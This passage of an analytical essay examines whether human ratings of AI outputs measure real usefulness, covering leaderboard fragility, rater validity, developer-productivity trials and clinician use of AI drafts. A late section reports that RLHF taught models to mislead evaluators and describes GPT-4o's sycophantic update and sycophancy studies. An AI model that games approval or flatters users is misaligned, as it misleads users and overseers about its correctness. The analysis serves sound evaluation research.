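StableVal assumes that each output has one true quality and treats departures from it as a rater's errors, although Bonagiri and colleagues present disagreement as "signal to model". If most physicians don't know the guideline, the one who does will look unreliable and her ratings will count for less. The researchers acknowledge that the method can obscure minority perspectives and that its assumption of independent errors may fail when raters share a bias.

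### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested stability differently in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (presented at ICLR 2026). They looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. To find it, they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to confirm that the ranking changed.

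| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4. Both removed votes were losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Rankings based on AI judges' votes were about as fragile as those based on people's.

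These are worst cases, since removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The experiment mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, so calling one of them the best gave users no information. It doesn't show that the two votes were mistakes.

In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data overturns it. The rule works differently for small and large datasets. If model A beats model B in 5,050 of 10,000 votes, removing 101 of A's wins, about 1% of the votes, reverses the result, and the lead is well within what chance could produce. If A wins 501,000 of a million votes, removing 0.2% of the votes, again from A's wins, reverses the result, but the lead is two standard deviations from an even split. That lead is probably real but too small to matter to anyone choosing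 a model. The NBA result fits this reading, since basketball results don't come from raters who might judge badly.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's rankings are more robust because experts judged carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, and rankings are harder to overturn when the leaders' scores are further apart. A leaderboard could avoid much of the problem by showing close models as tied. Chatbot Arena already does this when confidence intervals overlap, though the researchers found cases in which a model still lost its sole first place after a few votes were dropped.

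### Leaderboards for people who want different things

A stable ranking can still serve many users badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example with six models, a to f. Suppose 60% of users rank them from a to f, best to worst, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Each model then wins 60% of its comparisons with every model later in the alphabet, so Bradley-Terry ranks them from a to f. The top three are the three models that the 40% like least.

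More votes wouldn't reveal the problem. The researchers construct a second population with exactly the same pairwise results, but in which everyone's favourite is among the top three. To distinguish the two populations, a leaderboard would have to collect votes on several pairs from the same user.

The proposed remedy is *local stability*, a condition from the theory of elections. A top k is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model in it. In the example, the top three fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. Replacing c with f fixes this, because the majority keeps its two favourites and the minority gets its first choice.

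Haghtalab and colleagues built algorithms intended to achieve this at every cutoff and tested them on simulated users. They gave each of LMArena's 20 largest prompt categories its own typical ranking of 20 models, then generated users whose preferences varied around those rankings. When users' preferences stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five both failed the condition. The new rankings met it at every cutoff.

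The simulation treats a prompt category as a type of person, although the same user may ask for both code and poems. The algorithms also need to choose which pairs each user sees, so they can't rerank the votes LMArena has already collected. Third place on such a leaderboard also no longer means third best. Model f is in the top three although 60% of users like it least, so the site would have to explain what its ranking means.

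Local stability also protects preferences based on a mistake. If 40% of patients favour a chatbot that never mentions kidney damage, that chatbot could rank in the top three on a locally stable leaderboard.

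## Whether ratings predict how useful an output proves to be

Correcting for harsh or lenient raters and counting votes more fairly can adjust ratings, but neither adds information from outside them. If patients give chatbot A an average of 4.5 and chatbot B 3.5, those scores still don't show which chatbot's patients end up better off. Finding out requires letting people use the replies and tracking how they fare.

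### Comparing ratings with a later outcome

Suppose the organisers want to test the criterion validity of patients' usefulness ratings. They have patients rate 200 replies to questions about painkillers and lock the ratings. They then send the replies, regardless of rating, to other patients who have asked the same questions. Two weeks later, a pharmacist who hasn't seen the ratings asks these patients what they took and scores how safe the choice was. The organisers then correlate the ratings with the safety scores.

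The outcome should be measured independently of the raters and their ratings. If the same patients rated a reply and later reported how well it had worked, those who liked the reply might be generous both times. A pharmacist who knew the ratings when judging the outcome might lean towards them too. The choice of outcome measure also needs to be justified, since AI-written patches that pass a project's tests often fail its maintainers' review.

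Sending the replies regardless of rating matters because a hospital that sends only the best-rated ones leaves little variation to study. Let r be the correlation over all replies, and let u be the standard deviation of ratings among the replies sent, divided by the standard deviation among all of them. Under the usual assumptions, the correlation among the replies sent is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

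With r = 0.6 and u = 0.5, the result is 0.35. Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable in medicine, because nobody should send a patient a reply that a rater has flagged as dangerous.

Unreliable measurement also hides a real relation. Statisticians call this *attenuation*, and if the errors in the two measures are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcome)

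Suppose the true correlation between usefulness and safe choices is 0.6, a single patient's rating has a reliability of 0.5, and the pharmacist's score has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation is then 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.38, so the ratings seem to explain 14% of the variation in outcomes instead of 36%. Averaging three patients' ratings raises their reliability to 0.75 and the observed correlation to 0.46.

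Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the ratings' reliability. The corrected figure estimates how strongly the quality that the ratings are meant to measure is related to usefulness, but a hospital that plans to rely on one patient's rating per reply will get only the predictive power of the observed correlation, 0.38. If the errors in the two measures aren't independent, a shared halo effect has already inflated the observed correlation, and the correction inflates it further.

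Small samples add uncertainty. With 20 replies, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.38 runs from about −0.07 to 0.70, compared with about 0.25 to 0.49 with 200 replies.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Two linked experiments on research ideas come close to this design. In the first, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*) paid 49 researchers $300 each to propose a new way of prompting language models on one of seven topics. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated thousands of ideas on the same topics and selected 49. Si also selected 49 of the agent's ideas by hand, and 17 ideas appeared in both selections.

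An AI model rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Then 79 researchers, 24 of whom had also contributed ideas, wrote 298 blind reviews with scores from 1 to 10. Human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, the agent's selection 5.64 and the hand-picked selection 5.81. Both AI selections still scored significantly higher than the human ideas when Si and colleagues averaged each idea's reviews, and when they compared the scores each reviewer gave to AI and human ideas.

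The reviews gave some grounds for doubt even then. Si and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers in half and checked whether the two halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter. They agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). The human ideas also weren't their writers' best work. Most of the writers had thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

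*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes the second experiment, in which 43 other researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Participants chose topics they knew, and the organisers randomly assigned each of them an idea without saying whether it came from a human or an AI. Participants spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. A panel of 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code. The table shows the ideas' average scores before and after they were carried out.

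| Score (1–10) | Human ideas | Change | AI ideas | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 to 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 to 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 to 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 to 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 to 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 to 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 to 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 to 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores. They also finished lower on all four, but those final differences were not significant when each idea counted once. Si and colleagues found significant differences on most scores when they counted every review separately, but that test is weaker because reviews of the same paper aren't independent.

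The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. The second group could see whether the methods had worked, and also noticed weak baselines and high computing costs that the first group had rarely mentioned.

### How much the execution explains

The drop would be weaker evidence about the original ratings if the AI ideas had been carried out less well than the human ones. People working on the AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the human ideas, though they knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave both groups the same average for code quality (3.58 out of 5) and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original idea (6.42 and 6.48 out of 10).

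Participants made about three changes per idea in each group, all to experimental details. Some changes corrected mistakes, such as one AI idea's use of a dataset that didn't exist. The changes that could have hurt the AI ideas most were in six projects, where participants replaced the proposed human evaluation with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One of the six had received high excitement scores largely because it planned to work with native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of that work. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without these six ideas, and the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

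Luck in the first round of scoring may explain more. The 24 AI ideas that participants carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for the full sets of AI ideas in the first experiment. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, slightly below the 5.10 for their full set. When scores are noisy, ideas that score high by chance tend to score lower when rated again, even if nobody has worked on them. If these differences were entirely due to luck, they would account for 0.7 to 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' changes in effectiveness, leaving about a point.

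Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished. Only one project ended because its idea was too vague to carry out. Si and colleagues report that the other projects that stopped did so for personal reasons, but participants with dull ideas may find personal reasons to stop more easily.

Within each group, the early scores barely predicted the later ones. The correlation for effectiveness was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas, and the correlation for excitement among AI ideas was −0.32. These figures are only weak evidence that the scores are unrelated. With 24 AI ideas, the confidence interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, and the reviewers' poor agreement would have made any real relation look weaker. There is stronger evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas as a group, and that error is more serious when comparing two sources of ideas.

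The outcome in this experiment was itself a set of ratings, though of finished experiments, so it can't show whether a project later influenced other researchers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models, so the scores don't indicate how good an AI's research ideas would be today.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

Programmers' impressions of AI tools can be checked against the time their work actually takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

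For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results translate as follows.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The confidence interval for the 19% slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Economists and machine-learning researchers made even less accurate forecasts, expecting tasks to take 39% and 38% less time, respectively.

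The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they had spent after finishing each task and usually recorded their screens. Adding up these reports evidently gave a different answer from asking for an overall impression at the end. A developer who finishes a task with AI can't observe how long it would have taken without it, so she has to estimate. She may rely on what she expected, much as users did when a description of their chatbot raised or lowered their ratings. She may also mistake ease for speed. In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible.

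The same developers were good at predicting how long a task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual time when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. They had years of feedback about which tasks were long, but very little about how much time AI saved. One person's judgement can therefore have good criterion validity for task length but poor validity for the time AI saves.

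METR's next experiment made the 2025 slowdown finding out of date but didn't produce a firm new estimate. From August 2025, METR (2026) followed 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, through more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment missed many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Participants who ran several AI agents at once had trouble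 saying how long any one task had taken.

A reanalysis suggests that the developers could partly predict which tasks AI would speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If that difference is real, leaving such tasks out would bias the estimated speedup downward, as METR suspects.

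METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and found a median reported speedup from AI of three times. The median reported increase in the *value* of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. A worker can sincerely report both figures if some of the work she does with AI is work she would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours with AI on an analysis that would have taken 45, and ten hours on charts that would have taken 75. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, three times as fast. Without AI, she would have skipped the charts and finished 40/45 of the analysis in the same time. If the charts are worth a tenth as much as the whole analysis, her week's work is only 1.24 times as valuable as it would have been without AI.

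METR looked at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

### Drafts that clinicians like but often don't use

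Hospitals have produced the largest body of evidence on what people do with AI text after they receive it. In many American health systems, software drafts a reply to a patient's message, and the clinician can start from the draft or from a blank page. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. Raters often judged the drafts to be as informative as clinicians' own replies and more empathetic. In three pilots that reported how often clinicians started from the draft, the overall rates were 12%, 17.5% and 20%.

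The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't show that highly rated drafts go unused, because most of the ratings came from simulations and the usage figures came from live clinics. One of the pilots gives more direct evidence. Clinicians gave fewer thumbs-down ratings after its organisers improved the instructions to the AI, but they used the drafts no more often. Use reached 35.8% in a later follow-up that added nurses. Better instructions did go with higher use in a New York health system, where *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports a rise from 12% to 20% among 75 health professionals.

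Low use doesn't necessarily mean the drafts were poor. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that clinicians never answered. A physician who can answer "yes, that's fine" in a few seconds also doesn't need a four-paragraph draft, even a good one.

Testing whether ratings predict use requires ratings of drafts and a record of how those same drafts were used. Hong, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Application of unified health large language model evaluation framework*, had suitable data for 42 messages: the AI's draft, the clinician's decision about using it and the reply the clinician finally sent. The decisions correlated strongly with automated metrics, but this does not show that human ratings predict use. One of the metrics measures how many words two texts share. If the researchers used it to compare each draft with the final reply, part of the correlation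 was automatic, because a clinician who starts from a draft will keep many of its words.

Even use is only a proxy for usefulness. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world started from the draft 58% of the time. Those who kept more than a tenth of the draft wrote their replies faster, so their judgement that a draft was worth keeping did predict a saving in writing time, though the messages with better drafts may also have been easier to answer. But clinicians took longer to read before acting, and the total time they spent on messages stayed about the same. Hu and colleagues likewise found no significant change in reply times in the studies that measured them, although many clinicians felt they were saving time.

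Clinicians also use drafts that are wrong. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. A hospital that judged drafts by how often physicians sent them unchanged would have counted those faulty drafts as successes.

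Researchers at Dartmouth have tried a finer outcome, how much editing a draft needs. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compares drafts with clinicians' replies by content and theme. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that the project drew on 146,000 conversations, that drafts often needed edits, and that a method called TADPOLE reduced the editing by 26%. Comparing content is better than counting changed characters, as one earlier pilot did. Changing "you can take ibuprofen" to "you can't take ibuprofen" reverses the advice but alters only two characters, while deleting a friendly closing sentence may alter a hundred.

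### When ratings become the target of training

A rating that predicts outcomes well can stop doing so once developers train a model to earn it. Suppose a rating is the sum of two independent parts, the quality of the answer and its persuasiveness, with variances V_q and V_p. If both parts are normally distributed and training favours outputs rated d points above average, the average gain in quality is

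d × V_q / (V_q + V_p)

Suppose the original outputs have a variance of 1 in quality (V_q) and 0.25 in persuasiveness (V_p). Ratings then have a correlation of 0.89 with quality, and 80% of any gain in ratings is a gain in quality. But it may be much easier to train a model to sound confident than to be right more often. If its outputs come to vary more in persuasiveness, so that V_p is 4, the correlation falls to 0.45 and only 20% of any further gain in ratings is a gain in quality. The organisers' validation from before training then no longer applies, even though the raters haven't changed.

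*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) demonstrated the problem using models that are now old. The models were trained in the ordinary way, with a reward meant to reflect human approval, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. After training, people with a few minutes to check each output approved more of them, but the outputs were not correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

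The researchers also rewarded models for correctness, using the known answers and the programs' tests. Correctness then rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the reward didn't depend on how well the models explained their answers, so evaluators often chose "unsure". A developer who relied on approval alone could have rejected the more accurate model. Persuasiveness can still be useful, because a correct answer won't help a patient if nobody believes it.

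In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

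Also in April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, where it ranked second. The version people could download was different, and it ranked around 32nd when the site added it. Meta had tuned the experimental model for conversation, and its answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emoji. Voters did like it, but anyone who chose the downloadable version because of those votes got a different model.

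In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with models that either readily took their side or didn't. Across two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got the sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better and were more willing to use the model again. The experiments measured willingness rather than later behaviour, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Still, training on those ratings would have made the model more sycophantic.

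Developers can test whether training has made a model more convincing without making it more correct. They have raters judge some outputs already known to be wrong, before and after each round of training, and see whether raters approve more of the wrong ones afterwards. The test works only if developers keep its results out of the training reward, and only for tasks where someone can establish what is wrong.

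### When the rating is the outcome

As with clarity, users' own reports are the best measure of whether they enjoyed a story or felt supported by a conversation, so there is no further outcome for their ratings to predict.

The same reports are only indirect evidence for a claim such as "the chatbot makes people less lonely". Testing that claim requires comparing users, some weeks later, with similar people who didn't use the chatbot. Users of a flattering model may feel well supported while their friendships get worse.

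Whether clinicians' reports are good evidence that drafted replies are useful depends on why the hospital bought the software. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues review, clinicians reported a significantly lower workload and less exhaustion after the drafts arrived, although their reply times hadn't changed. Their relief is poor evidence that the software worked if the hospital wanted to save time. But if it wanted to reduce burnout, how exhausted clinicians feel is the outcome it was trying to change. The hospital would still need a comparison group without the software to show that the drafts were responsible, and a check that patients were getting safe replies.
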